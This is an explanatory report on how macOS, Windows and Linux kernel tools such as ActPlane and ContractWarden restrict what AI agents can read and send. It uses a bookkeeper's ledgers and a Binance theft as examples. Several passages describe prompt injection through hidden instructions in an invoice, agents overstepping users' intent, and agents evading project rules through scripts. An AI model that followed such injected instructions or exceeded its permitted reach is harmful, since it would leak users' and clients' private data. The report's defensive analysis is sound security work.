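Developers objected mainly to Apple's account of what the permission is for. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, found that only a handful of the apps with Full Disk Access on his MacBook Pro were backup apps. The others included app launchers, a newsreader, Apple's own image editor Pixelmator Pro and an American football game. He agreed with Apple about the risk from agents but worried that Apple might reserve the permission for backups.

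Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, argued that the existing system pushed developers to request more access than they needed. His spam filter needs the user's mail, not their iMessages or browser history, but he could not ask for the mail alone. Apps also could not request Full Disk Access through a standard dialog with a stated reason, so each developer had to write instructions for finding the right page in System Settings. After granting access, the user could not see what the app had done with it.

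### Choosing folders in macOS 27.3

Apple put its first answer into the second beta of macOS 27.3 on 16 November. A user who adds an app to the Full Disk Access list now sees a dialog whose default button lets her choose particular folders. To give the app everything, she has to do the following, according to Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* and Tsai:

1. Click "Bypass System Protections" instead of the default button.
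2. Click a separate OK button for each thing the app will be able to do. One covers reading, changing, deleting and exporting all her data. Another covers hidden and recently deleted photos, and a third covers browsing websites as her.
3. Click "Turn On Full Disk Access", which doesn't work until she has clicked all the OK buttons.
4. Enter her password and confirm the change.

Afterwards, the Files & Folders page shows a permanent warning sign beside the app. Viticci (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* that macOS also lists apps with Full Disk Access in the menu bar.

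The bookkeeper could now give her agent the folders it needs and keep her mail and browser history protected. But Tsai points out that there is no read-only option, so if she lets the agent use a folder of old tax guidance, it can rewrite the guidance too. He also notes that in beta 2 an app could not specify which folders it needed or detect which ones the user had chosen. On its support page, Apple advises users who are unsure to contact the developer and to wait before granting anything.

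The changes apply only to new requests, so an agent that got Full Disk Access in September keeps it after the update, and the user never sees the new warnings. To narrow an old permission, the user has to remove the app from the list, add it again and choose folders when macOS gives the option. People who approved an agent without understanding what they were doing are the most likely to need this, but they have little reason to open the settings page.

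Developers of backup apps can ask Apple for an entitlement (a right recorded in the app's signature) that keeps the simpler dialog. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, reports that known apps were temporarily keeping their existing behaviour without the entitlement.

The third beta of macOS 27.3, released in early December, added Private Folders, which lets apps request access to specific sensitive folders instead of the whole disk (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). This partly addresses Tsai's complaint that developers had to ask for access to everything. The permission dialog also shows how many emails or messages the app could read (Levytam, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*). macOS 27.3 was still in beta on 6 December, so Apple could change any of this before the release.

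The number of items a program could read is easier to understand than the phrase "Full Disk Access". Someone who expects an agent to read this week's mail may hesitate on learning that it could read 60,000 messages from the past twelve years. But the number measures only quantity, and a folder with three tax returns may be more sensitive than 60,000 newsletters.

### Permission to control other apps

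Many agents also work by operating other programs, clicking their buttons and reading the screen. In macOS 27.2, a single switch called Device Control and Data Access allows all of this. An app with this permission can send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app, according to a description quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026).

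macOS 27.3 divides the switch in two. Accessibility is now for assistive technologies such as screen readers. Everything else comes under System & App Protection Override, where the user can choose which apps the agent may control. For each one, she decides whether the agent must ask first or may take control at any time. The bookkeeper could let her agent operate Mail whenever it likes and leave every other program off the list. She should be especially careful with the spreadsheet program, because an agent that controls it can have it open a ledger.

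If the user bypasses these protections, the agent gets Full Disk Access. It can also see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke, so it could record a password as the user types it.

macOS 27.3 also displays an indicator in the menu bar while one app controls another. Pogorelec reports that several early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss it, including one who saw it for window management tools that he had already approved. Heer expects a related problem with the warnings themselves. In *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* (2026), he gives the example of Unclack, a tiny utility that mutes the microphone while the user is typing. It has to monitor the keyboard all the time, and macOS can't easily distinguish it from a program that steals passwords. If people see the same alarming dialog for harmless utilities, they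 may take it less seriously when an agent triggers it.

### Apple's own assistant

Some critics see a commercial motive in Apple's warnings. Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, has capabilities comparable to Full Disk Access, but users don't go through the new dialogs to enable them, and Siri doesn't appear in the Full Disk Access list. Viticci has some sympathy with the argument that the warnings suit Apple because they discourage people from using competitors' agents. Heer asks why most people would approve an outside agent after being warned that it can read and monitor everything, when the built-in one already has their data.

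Viticci replies that nobody has lost anything. Experienced users can still give Codex or Claude the whole disk by clicking a few more buttons. Other people gain a choice, and those who don't trust Meta or OpenAI may be more willing to install an agent if they can confine it to one folder. Heer had not thought of it that way, but he still expects some kinds of information to be available only through Full Disk Access.

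The reply answers the fear that Apple would shut other agents out, and answers it well, but it doesn't justify treating Siri differently. Prompt injection doesn't depend on who made the assistant. If Siri reads the invoice with hidden instructions, it faces the same attack as any other agent, and the bookkeeper can't use the Full Disk Access list to keep it out of her files. Her trust in Apple as the maker of her operating system doesn't remove that risk, though one could argue it means a dialog about Apple would tell her little.

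### Agent accounts on Windows

Microsoft's approach begins with a separate account for the agent. Its support page *Experimental Agentic Features* describes a preview that Microsoft began testing in late 2025. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer. Windows then creates standard accounts for agents and runs the agents in an "agent workspace", a separate session with its own desktop, so that they can work while the user does something else.

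The agent's account has very limited access to the user's profile folder until the user allows more. The user can let it use six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. It can also open any folder that every account on the computer can open, such as the public folders.

In December 2025, Microsoft added a consent dialog and a settings page for each agent. The user can set Windows to always allow an agent to use her files, ask every time, or never allow it. This choice covers all six folders together, so she can't allow Downloads and refuse Documents.

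| | macOS 27.3 beta | Windows agent accounts, December 2025 preview |
|---|---|---|
| What the permission belongs to | The responsible application | The agent's own account |
| Smallest choice when an agent asks for files | Particular folders | All six folders |
| Can the user require a question every time? | Yes, for controlling other apps | Yes, for files |

The Windows consent is too broad for the bookkeeper, because an agent allowed to rename invoices in Downloads can also read Clients in Documents. An administrator could add an entry to the access control list of Clients that denies access to the agent's account, which is possible only because the agent has its own account. Alternatively, the bookkeeper could move Clients elsewhere in her profile, outside the six folders. That would expose the folder on a Mac, but on Windows the agent's account has no permission there by default. Moving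 it to the top level of the C: drive would not protect it, because every account on the computer can normally read new folders there.

None of this applies to an agent that she downloads and starts herself in the usual way. The agent still runs under her account, and Windows shows no dialog when it opens the Clients folder. Microsoft Execution Containers can restrict such an agent to listed paths, but only if its developer uses them.

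### The file-access switch on Windows

Windows also has a "File system" switch on the Privacy & security pages in Settings, with a list of apps below it and similar switches for documents, pictures and other libraries. Turning it off does not stop every app from reading the user's files, although a user might reasonably assume that it does.

The switch works for packaged apps that run in the AppContainer sandbox. Such an app must request broad file access in its package. It can't directly access most of the disk, so a Windows component opens files on its behalf and can check the switch first.

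A traditional desktop program doesn't go through this component. It runs with the user's access token and requests the file directly from the kernel, which checks only the token and the file's access control list. Turning off the switch changes neither. According to Microsoft's help page on file system access, desktop apps may not appear in the list and the setting doesn't affect them. Most command-line agents, code editors and browsers are desktop programs. An agent from the Microsoft Store can also be one, because developers can package a desktop program and declare that it runs with full trust.

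In February 2026, Microsoft announced User Transparency and Consent, a plan for Windows to ask users before apps access sensitive resources such as files, the camera or the microphone, as phones do. Microsoft said the change would arrive in phases. Until it covers desktop programs, the bookkeeper should assume that the file-system switch doesn't restrict her agent.

### Do people read permission dialogs?

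Better dialogs help only if people read and understand them. The best measurements of whether they do come from phones and browsers, which have shown such messages to a great many people.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. At that time, Android listed an app's permissions on a screen before installation. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. These figures don't carry over directly to a Mac dialog, because they describe a list shown before installation rather than a request made while the app is running. Android has since switched to requests of that kind.

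Questions that appear while the app runs have a different weakness. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week. The phones took occasional screenshots and recorded each time an app used protected data. The participants later reviewed the screenshots and judged whether they would have allowed the access. Of the participants, 80% would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests. They cared about what they had been doing at the time and whether the app seemed to need the data for it.

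A single answer can't account for changing circumstances. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and colleagues tested how well different methods predicted 131 people's permission decisions. Their best software, which considered the circumstances, was wrong 3.2% of the time. Asking once and reusing the answer, as macOS does for Documents, produced about four times as many errors. The problem is probably worse for an agent than for a phone app, because the same agent may sort invoices one day and follow a stranger's instructions the next.

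Tan and colleagues (2014) surveyed 772 smartphone users and found that they were significantly more likely to approve an iPhone permission request if it included the developer's explanation. Tsai wanted Mac apps to be able to explain why they need Full Disk Access, and a good explanation would help the bookkeeper decide. But the agent's developer would write it, and macOS can't check whether it is true.

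Users heed some warnings, but how often they do so can differ widely between browsers, even for the same kind of problem. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, they continued past a third of Firefox's and 70% of Chrome's.

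The closest evidence on Apple's row of OK buttons comes from *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo et al., 2013), which tested dialogs that stopped people from continuing until they had paid attention to the important part, for example by making them wait. In one experiment, participants first saw many dialogs in which one field contained nothing useful, so they got used to ignoring it. The researchers then put critical information in that field. People whose dialogs forced them to attend to the field were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary dialog. Apple's design also delays the dangerous button, so it may well do better than the old switch. But people can easily click OK three times without reading, and there seems to be no published test of the new dialogs.

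### Approval fatigue with AI agents

A coding agent can ask for permission several times a minute, because its software may request approval for each command or file change, whereas a phone app may ask only a few times in its lifetime. The user has to answer the agent's requests in addition to those from the operating system.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show that people click without thinking, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of the requests if that share were harmless. To measure carelessness, researchers would need to know how many of the approved requests the user should have refused, as Bravo-Lillo's group did by planting the information themselves.

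Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives better evidence of how behaviour changes with experience. New users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This can be a sensible way to supervise work on code, which the user can usually restore. It protects the bookkeeper's ledgers less, because interrupting an agent after it has sent a file to someone does not bring the file back.

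One remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic found in internal use that putting Claude Code in a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions within the folders and network limits the sandbox allowed. The bookkeeper could do the same by letting her agent work freely in Downloads and Letters. Requests for anything else would then be rare enough for her to read.

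Software can also handle routine approvals. Claude Code's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, uses a second model to review the agent's actions and block those that seem to go beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. That is probably better than a tired person who approves everything, but it isn't good enough to justify removing the rule on Clients.

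## What an AI tool can still reach through permitted programs

The rule on the Clients folder blocks the bookkeeper's agent but must allow the spreadsheet program, which the agent may be able to control. To judge how safe her ledgers are, she needs to count both the files the agent can open itself and the files that any program acting for it can open.

### Working out the full reach

The agent can reach every file that the rules let it open. It can also reach every file that the rules let another program open, if it can get that program to carry out its instructions, either directly or through a chain of other programs.

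Suppose the bookkeeper has let her agent control Mail and the spreadsheet program, but not the backup program:

```
agent → Mail
agent → spreadsheet program

opens(agent)                = Downloads, Letters
opens(Mail)                 = her mailbox
opens(spreadsheet program)  = Clients
opens(backup program)       = Clients, the backup disk
```

She starts with the agent and adds the programs it can direct, Mail and the spreadsheet program. Neither of those can direct anything else, so she stops there and combines the files each program can open. The agent's full reach is Downloads, Letters, her mailbox and Clients. Clients is included even though the folder rule refuses the agent, because the spreadsheet program can act as a confused deputy and open the folder on the agent's behalf. The agent can't reach the backup disk because no arrow leads to the backup program.

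She could fix this by taking away the spreadsheet program's access to Clients, but then she couldn't do her job. It's better to remove the arrow from the agent to the spreadsheet program. Folder rules and sandboxes mostly control which files a program can open, so she usually has to change the arrows between programs with a different tool.

The full reach can also grow without any change to the agent's permissions or to the rule on Clients. Suppose she removes the arrow to the spreadsheet program, installs an automation tool that controls that program, and lets the agent run the tool's routines. The agent can then reach Clients again by directing the automation tool, which can direct the spreadsheet program.

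The result is an upper limit. To learn what a ledger contains, the agent needs the spreadsheet program to open it and a way to get the contents back, such as an exported file in Downloads or a view of the screen. Damaging the ledger requires only that the program open it, so an agent that can click in the spreadsheet's window but can't see its contents could still overwrite a year of figures.

### Indirect routes to a protected file

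**Control of other programs.** An agent can direct a program by clicking its buttons, sending it commands, or making requests to a service it runs. On a Mac, the bookkeeper can block the clicking by leaving the spreadsheet program and Finder off the agent's list under System & App Protection Override. Finder matters as much as the spreadsheet program, because her rule lets it read, change and delete everything in Clients. For a program that runs as a service, such as a database, she needs a password that the agent doesn't have. A sandbox only partly helps, because it doesn't cover a copy of the spreadsheet program that she had already opened herself.

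**Screen reading.** A program with permission to record the screen can read any ledger displayed on it. File rules don't apply because the spreadsheet program has already opened the file. The agent gets only what is visible, but that may include notifications and other windows. She can withhold the permission, share a single window where the system allows it, or close her ledgers first. The agent workspace on Windows also keeps her windows out of the agent's view.

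**Connectors and plug-ins.** A connector links an AI service to an online account, such as a mailbox or a cloud drive. The AI company's servers often fetch files directly from the account provider's servers, bypassing the bookkeeper's laptop, so nothing installed there can block the request. She has to set the limits in the online account by connecting one folder instead of the whole drive, choosing read-only access where she can, and checking the list of connected services from time to time. A plug-in usually runs on the laptop with the same access as the program that hosts it, so she should turn off any AI plug-in in the spreadsheet program that she doesn't want reading the Clients folder.

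**Synced copies.** If the bookkeeper has turned on iCloud syncing for Desktop and Documents, iCloud uploads the Clients folder and can make it available on her other computers. Her access rule applies only on the laptop, so an agent on another Mac could open the same ledgers, as could an online assistant connected to her iCloud Drive. She can move Clients out of the synced folders and protect it with a rule in its new location, or set an equivalent rule on every device. She could also encrypt the files before they sync, which works as long as the agent can't get the key.

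**Backups.** The backup disk holds readable copies of the ledgers, which are the only means of recovery if an agent deletes the originals. An agent that can write to the disk is therefore more dangerous than one that can only read it. Unplugging the disk between backups protects against both kinds of access. An online backup service can offer similar protection if it keeps old versions that nobody can delete from the laptop. Encrypting the disk helps when it is unplugged or stolen, but once the bookkeeper unlocks it, programs on the laptop can read it as usual.

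**Pasting and uploading.** The bookkeeper may give the agent a ledger herself, by pasting figures into a chat window or dragging a file onto it. The Mac treats dragging a file as approval, and pasting doesn't involve a file. This is the hardest route to block with software, because she is allowed to read the ledger and is using the programs as their makers intended. She can instead give the agent a copy with the names and account numbers removed. Anything she has already pasted may remain in the agent's saved conversations or on the AI company's servers, where a new rule on the Clients folder has no effect.

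### Misuse of files the agent may read

Rules about which programs may open a file also can't stop the agent from misusing the files it needs for its work. Her agent may read everything in Downloads, which still contains the accountant's emailed ledger. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to send that ledger to a stranger and the agent follows it, the kernel allows both the file read and the network connection because each is permitted, and it has no record of the reason for either.

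An attacker needs three things for this kind of theft: a secret the agent can read, a way to get text to the agent, and a way to send the secret out. The bookkeeper can often remove one of them. For example, she could use one agent to read strangers' email, with no access to any client's papers, and another to draft letters, with no access to the mailbox or the web. The second agent would still need to connect to its model, but it would have no email tool to misuse.

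Even without an attacker, an agent drafting letters to two clients could mistakenly put one client's bank balance in the other's letter. Access control would not stop this, because both clients' files are in the agent's allowed folder and writing the letters is its job. A separate session for each client, with only that client's papers in the allowed folder, would prevent this mistake. Otherwise, someone has to read the letters before they go out.

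### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters report on the company's investigation, gives this sequence:

1. In June, a developer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which store and trade cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the incident had exposed who worked on the team.
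2. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after being interviewed by a fictitious company. The interviews included a video meeting with its supposed chief executive.
3. On 20 October, the attacker used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the first wallet developer's system and that of another wallet developer.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used the other wallet developer's computer, with credentials stolen from the first, to run the script that began the theft. It took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes. Nearly four hours later, money was still leaving.

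The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence of a leak of the wallets' private keys, the secret numbers that authorise payments. The attacker had apparently gained access to a service and used it to submit withdrawals. So protecting the files that contained the keys would not have been enough, because the attacker could direct a program that was able to make payments.

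In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the only new element was the victim's AI tool. The attack also involved a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, all of which were familiar and none of which needed an AI model. Segal argues that people have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI but have rarely asked what hackers can do with the AI tools their victims already run. He calls this the first large incident in which the second question appears in the public record.

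Segal is probably right about the old techniques, which security staff would recognise from many earlier thefts. But it's hard to tell how much the AI tool contributed, because neither report explains how the attacker used it. The attacker might have given it malicious instructions, used the engineer's login or exploited a software fault, and each would need a different fix. The case therefore shouldn't count as prompt injection. It does show an attacker moving from one engineer's computer to two others using a tool that the company had installed for its staff.

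Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, has since said that the theft might be connected with overly broad access granted when the company introduced its internal AI tools, according to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Yahoo Finance. The final technical cause was still unknown. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* reports that she said on 28 November that Binance had loosened some permissions during the year and would now limit employees to the information their jobs require. The company is also setting up sandboxes on its devices that can raise an alert when they detect danger.

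If the tool had more access to the wallet developers' computers than the second engineer did, Binance could have removed that step by having the tool act with its user's rights. Segal recommends addressing an earlier step by running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. The job interview's malicious code would then have had no work files, company logins or AI tools to use.

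### Rules that follow the data

All the rules described so far decide about one request at a time. A data-flow rule also considers what happened earlier. For example, the bookkeeper might let her agent read Clients but refuse it the network from then on. The system enforces such a rule by attaching a label to the data's first reader and passing it along:

| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| A process reads a file in Clients | The process gets the label |
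| A process with the label starts another | The new process gets the label |
| A process with the label writes to a file | The file gets the label |
| Another process reads that file | That process gets the label |
| A process with the label tries to use the network | The kernel refuses |

Suppose the agent runs a Python script that adds up the invoices in a ledger and writes the result to `totals.csv` in Downloads. The script gets the label when it opens the ledger, and `totals.csv` gets it from the script. If the agent opens `totals.csv` an hour later, the agent gets the label too and loses its network connection. A path rule for Clients would not have covered `totals.csv`, because the file is in Downloads. The same method covers a ledger that the spreadsheet program exports to the Desktop, if the system also tracks that program.

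The rule works poorly with an agent whose model runs online, because the agent has to send the model whatever it reads. Cutting off the network after it reads the first ledger stops the agent from working. A model that runs on the laptop avoids this problem. The bookkeeper could instead make an exception for the AI company's servers, but she would then be trusting the company, and any web search or connector its servers run, with the ledger. The kernel's labels don't stay attached to data sent to another computer.

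Labels also spread to files that contain no secrets. The system can detect that a process with the label wrote to a file, but not whether it wrote anything from a ledger. If the agent reads one ledger in the morning, every letter it drafts that day gets the label, including a note about office hours. And if the system tracks Mail, attaching the note to an email could cut Mail off from the network.

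### ActPlane

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for Linux. The system uses eBPF, which lets an administrator load small checking programs into a running kernel. A rule names a source, such as a file or program, and an operation that the source's label affects. For instance, a process that reads a file of passwords called `.env` gets that file's label, and a rule can then block the process from connecting to an outside address.

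ActPlane can respond to a violation in three ways. `block` refuses the operation before it happens. `kill` ends the process after the operation. `notify` lets the operation go ahead and sends the agent a message. For a secret file, `block` is the safest choice, because a process killed just after it makes a connection may already have caused harm.

Rules can also depend on the order of events. One rule in the paper stops a code commit unless the project's tests have passed since the last change to a source file. Zheng and colleagues found that 16% of 1,361 policies in the instruction files of 64 software projects depended on earlier events, so checking each request on its own could not have enforced them.

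They compared ActPlane with other methods on 190 recorded pieces of coding work, based on 38 rules. In 76 of these the agent followed the rule, and in 114 it broke the rule, either directly, through a script it had written earlier, or inside a file that looked harmless:

| Method | Violations put right, of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly stopped, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reviews each tool call | 44 | 28 |
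| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The first three methods detected 34% to 40% of the violations and almost none of those in harmless-looking files, because they check only the agent's requests to its tools. ActPlane detected 77% because its checks in the kernel also cover any programs those tools start.

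ActPlane without explanations detected 75% of the violations, nearly as many as the full version. Its row in the table looks worse because a violation counted as corrected only if the agent then complied, and agents that got a bare error seldom worked out how. The bookkeeper needs the upload to be refused and doesn't mind what the agent does next, so the detection rate is the better measure for her. ActPlane still missed nearly a quarter of the violations.

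Zheng and colleagues blame much of this on overly narrow rules, which an AI model had written from the projects' instructions. When they showed the model the missed cases and let it revise each rule once, detection rose to 95%. They tested the revised rules on the same cases, though, so the higher figure shows that the model can repair a rule after a failure but is weaker evidence that the repaired rule would catch a different violation.

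These tests also provide little evidence about stopping an upload after an agent has read a secret. The 38 rules came from a set of 607. Only 95 rules in that set tracked data from a particular file, and less than 1% of the checks concerned the network. Most of the rules covered which commands an agent may run and which files it may change.

A second test covered more of the bookkeeper's concerns, using 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that asked an agent to do something harmful, such as sending out passwords or tampering with financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Another model wrote the rules for each task beforehand from the task's description, which openly asked for the harmful act. ActPlane would not have that advantage against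 prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in an invoice turns up after the rules are in place.

Some of the 28 failures came from harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane doesn't evaluate. In others, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database through a separate service. ActPlane had a rule against the result but couldn't detect the change inside the service. This is the same problem shown by the arrow from the agent to the spreadsheet program, even though ActPlane was designed to follow data between programs.

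With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent's work and 6.5% to the time needed to build the Linux kernel, a much heavier job. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements, so they don't include the time needed to handle a violation.

Labels build up over a long session until the agent can do very little. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which they say clears inherited labels. But they also list process creation among the events that pass labels on, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Anyone using ActPlane to protect a secret should test what a new process inherits.

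### ContractWarden

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower system that also uses eBPF on Linux. It has only three settings for a file or folder: `allow` adds no restriction, `deny` refuses access, and `no_egress` allows access but cuts off the network for any process that uses the data. An AI model may propose the settings, but a person has to confirm each one. If the agent's model runs on the laptop, the bookkeeper could set Clients to `no_egress` and her passwords to `deny`.

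ContractWarden starts a task in this order:

1. A launcher creates the new process but holds it before it can run any of the agent's code.
2. The launcher sends the process's details and the confirmed settings to a privileged background service.
3. The service checks the settings, installs them in the kernel, and reads them back to make sure they are there.
4. The launcher lets the process run. If any earlier step fails, the process stays blocked.

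This prevents a program from opening a file before its rule takes effect, which can happen in systems that attach the rule after the program has started.

The kernel keeps two values for each process and file. `L` is a list of the tasks that have influenced it, with one bit for each of up to 64 tasks, and `E` is a single bit that is 1 if the network is off limits. When data can flow from one object to another, the receiver combines both sets of values:

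`(L1, E1) + (L2, E2) = (L1 or L2, E1 or E2)`

Since "or" never turns a 1 into a 0, a process can't clear its own restriction by mixing in harmless data or by loading a different program. Removing the rule doesn't clear it either, so a process that read a ledger under `no_egress` stays restricted after the bookkeeper changes the setting to `allow`.

ContractWarden checks network use when a process creates a socket, when it connects, and each time it sends data. The last check is important because an agent usually has a connection to its model open before it reads anything. If a system checked only new connections, the agent could read a ledger and send it over the connection already open.

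Cui and colleagues tested 19 properties 30 times each, and all 570 runs gave the expected result. A process lost network access after reading a protected file, even on a connection it had already opened. The restriction followed data through ordinary files, child processes, and the pipes and local sockets that programs use to exchange data. Hard links and renaming did not bypass it, because ContractWarden identifies a file by its number on the disk instead of its path. The tests also confirmed an expected limit on nested folders, where a folder's rule covered a file 31 levels down but not one 32 levels down.

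A perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Cui and colleagues chose the 19 properties to match their own design and wrote the tests, and nobody tried to break the system. They also ran each test once on ActPlane, which passed 9 and failed 3. The other 7 results were partial, unsupported or not comparable. One of ActPlane's main gaps was that it didn't check what was sent over an open connection. That gap may matter more to the bookkeeper than any difference in speed.

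They measured the speed of both systems on programs that did almost nothing except open and read files:

| Computer | ActPlane | ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 33% to 61% slower | 12% to 13% slower |
| Physical computer | 137% to 179% slower | 36% to 62% slower |

These figures are consistent with the 1.9% to 8.4% that Zheng and colleagues reported for ActPlane, because an agent spends most of its time waiting for its model or doing other work. In a separate measurement, a million rounds of opening, reading and closing a file took 1.02 seconds with ContractWarden and 0.76 seconds without it, a difference of about a quarter of a microsecond per round. No user would notice that when an agent opens a few hundred invoices. Cui and colleagues haven't measured the effect on network traffic or on a real agent's work.

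They list several gaps:

- ContractWarden doesn't protect a file that nobody has declared, and a person can confirm the wrong setting.
- It can't allow some network addresses and refuse others, so `no_egress` also cuts an agent off from an online model.
- It follows whole files and processes, so it can restrict a process that never used any secret data.
- It doesn't follow data through every channel between programs or through every kind of device.
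- It has no way for a trusted person to lift the restriction from a process that holds it.

The 19 tests did not cover screenshots, the clipboard, or whether a copied file keeps its label after the computer restarts. The bookkeeper would still need to look for old copies herself and deny the tool permission to record the screen.

### When the attacker controls more than the agent

Every rule relies on some part of the computer to enforce it. What survives an attack depends on how much of the computer the attacker has taken over:

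| What the attacker controls | What still holds | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Rules that the agent can't change | The agent's full reach |
| The bookkeeper's ordinary account | Rules that only an administrator can change | The reach of every program she can direct |
| The policy file | Limits already in force on running processes | Wider access for whatever starts next |
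| An administrator account | Some of Apple's protections on a Mac, and limits set on other computers | Control of most of the rules, and the power to turn them off |
| The kernel | Limits set on other computers, and encrypted files whose key is elsewhere | Everything the computer can read |

Malicious code running under the bookkeeper's account (the second row) has the permissions of an ordinary program, so Santa would block it from opening the Clients folder. But it may be able to control the spreadsheet program, and it can edit settings in her home folder, including an agent's permission rules.

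A changed policy file is harder to notice than a missing one. ContractWarden rejects settings with missing, duplicate or unknown entries, but if the only change is from `no_egress` to `allow`, those checks will not detect it and the kernel will enforce the wrong rule. Processes that ContractWarden has already restricted stay restricted, as does an agent that started under a Landlock ruleset. The bookkeeper should keep the policy where only an administrator can write to it. If she doubts the file, she should check it before restarting her agent.

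ActPlane separates rules loaded before the agent starts, which the agent can't weaken, from rules the agent writes for itself. Zheng and colleagues promise safety only for the first kind. They also say the compiler that translates the rules doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a bug there would weaken only the agent's own rules. This seems too generous, because the rules loaded at the start go through the same compiler, so a bug could weaken them too.

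Neither team claims its system can withstand a hostile administrator or a compromised kernel. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has no administrator rights, and Zheng and colleagues exclude attacks by anyone who holds the Linux privilege for loading eBPF programs. If the bookkeeper runs an agent with `sudo`, the agent could therefore remove the rules meant to restrict it. On a Mac, Apple's protections withstand some administrator actions, but they don't cover the rule on Clients.

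If the attacker controls the kernel, Santa, Landlock, ActPlane and ContractWarden can't rely on the information they get from it, and the attacker can read a ledger from memory while the spreadsheet program has it open. Encryption protects only the ledgers that the bookkeeper doesn't unlock on that computer. The attacker can't reach a disconnected backup disk until she plugs it in.

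## Writing, testing and maintaining the rules

The bookkeeper wrote her list of permitted programs from memory. It left out her payroll script and stopped her backup program from restoring files. An organisation can avoid many such mistakes by recording which programs open a folder before it blocks any of them. Santa and controlled folder access both have an audit mode, which logs what a rule would have blocked without blocking it.

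### From audit mode to enforcement

Suppose the bookkeeper joins an accounting firm with 40 employees, each of whom has a Mac with a Clients folder. The firm uses Santa and pays for North Pole Security's management service. It can write its rule in five steps:

1. Choose the folder. Fewer programs open Clients than open Documents, so a rule for Clients needs a shorter list. Staff should first move stray client files into it from Downloads and the Desktop.
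2. Turn on the rule in audit mode with no programs on the list, so that Santa logs every program that opens the folder. The firm must also set `AllowReadAccess` to false, or the log will leave out programs that only read.
3. Go through the log and decide which programs to keep. For each one, the firm should ask who uses it, whether it needs to write, and whether an AI agent can direct it.
4. Enforce the rule, on a few computers first.
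5. Review the list on a fixed date and after every major update to macOS.

Audit mode gives no protection, so an agent that could read the ledgers before the trial can still read them during it. A two-week trial also misses programs that staff use only at the end of a quarter.

The firm doesn't have to enforce the rule on every program at once. North Pole Security's *File Access Rules* describes settings for individual programs, which need Santa 2026.8 or later. The firm can set a doubtful program to "Audit", so that it keeps working and Santa records each access, while still blocking other programs' violations. These settings also fix a problem with the bookkeeper's handwritten rule, which let the backup program write to Clients. If the firm sets the backup program to "Deny" but allows it read access, the program can copy the ledgers but not change them. An agent set to "Deny" can also still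 read the files unless someone turns off its read access, so the firm has to change both settings to keep it out.

On Windows, audit mode for controlled folder access produces a shorter record. Microsoft's *Enable controlled folder access* explains that it logs changes by malicious or suspicious apps, so it omits all reads, as well as changes by programs that Defender already trusts. To record reads, an administrator has to use Windows' general file auditing and first mark the folder for auditing, because the default settings produce no events, according to Microsoft's *Audit File System*.

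The best published figures on such a rollout come from Figma, a design software company, and sysdesign-wiki's *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity* (2026) summarises its account. Figma used Santa to control which programs could start, beginning with the 10% of users who had run no unknown programs in the previous month. The rollout reached every laptop in about three months. During that time, any user could switch a laptop back to monitoring while the security team investigated a problem.

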